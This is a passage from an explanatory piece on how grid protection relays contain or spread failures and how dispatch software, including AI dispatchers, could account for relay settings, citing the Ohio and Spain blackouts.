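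None of these devices can determine whether disconnecting a line will help the grid as a whole. A remedial action scheme accounts for the wider grid, but it depends on computers and communication links that an intruder might reach.

### Which risks protection contains

Independent relays contain a fault on one piece of equipment well, whatever software dispatches the grid. If an AI dispatcher overloads a transformer and the insulation fails, the differential relay disconnects the transformer without a command from the dispatcher. Independent relays also contain many dispatch errors, if neighbouring lines have room for the extra power and the voltage stays within limits. A program that controls generator output but not the relays cannot stop them from disconnecting equipment.

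When the rest of the grid lacks the spare capacity to absorb a disconnection, relay trips spread the failure, as they did in Ohio and in Spain. An AI dispatcher could put a grid in the same condition without tampering with any relays if its model of the grid left out a critical limit. Making the relays harder to hack would not help, because the trips that spread the failure could all be responses to real grid conditions.

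Protection can make the situation worse when many sites share the same mistake, such as a default password or an overvoltage setting used by hundreds of solar farms. On a grid, a shared mistake can remove a large amount of generation at once, even if each relay protects different equipment and no site relies on another as its backup.

Dispatch software could account for this by including relay settings among its limits. Before accepting a schedule, the operator could simulate the loss of each major line together with one false trip nearby, and check whether the resulting voltage would push any other plant past its threshold. In Spain, that check would have needed the plants' actual relay settings, including the voltage on their side of the transformer. Almost a year after the blackout, the panel was still missing some of the relay recordings.
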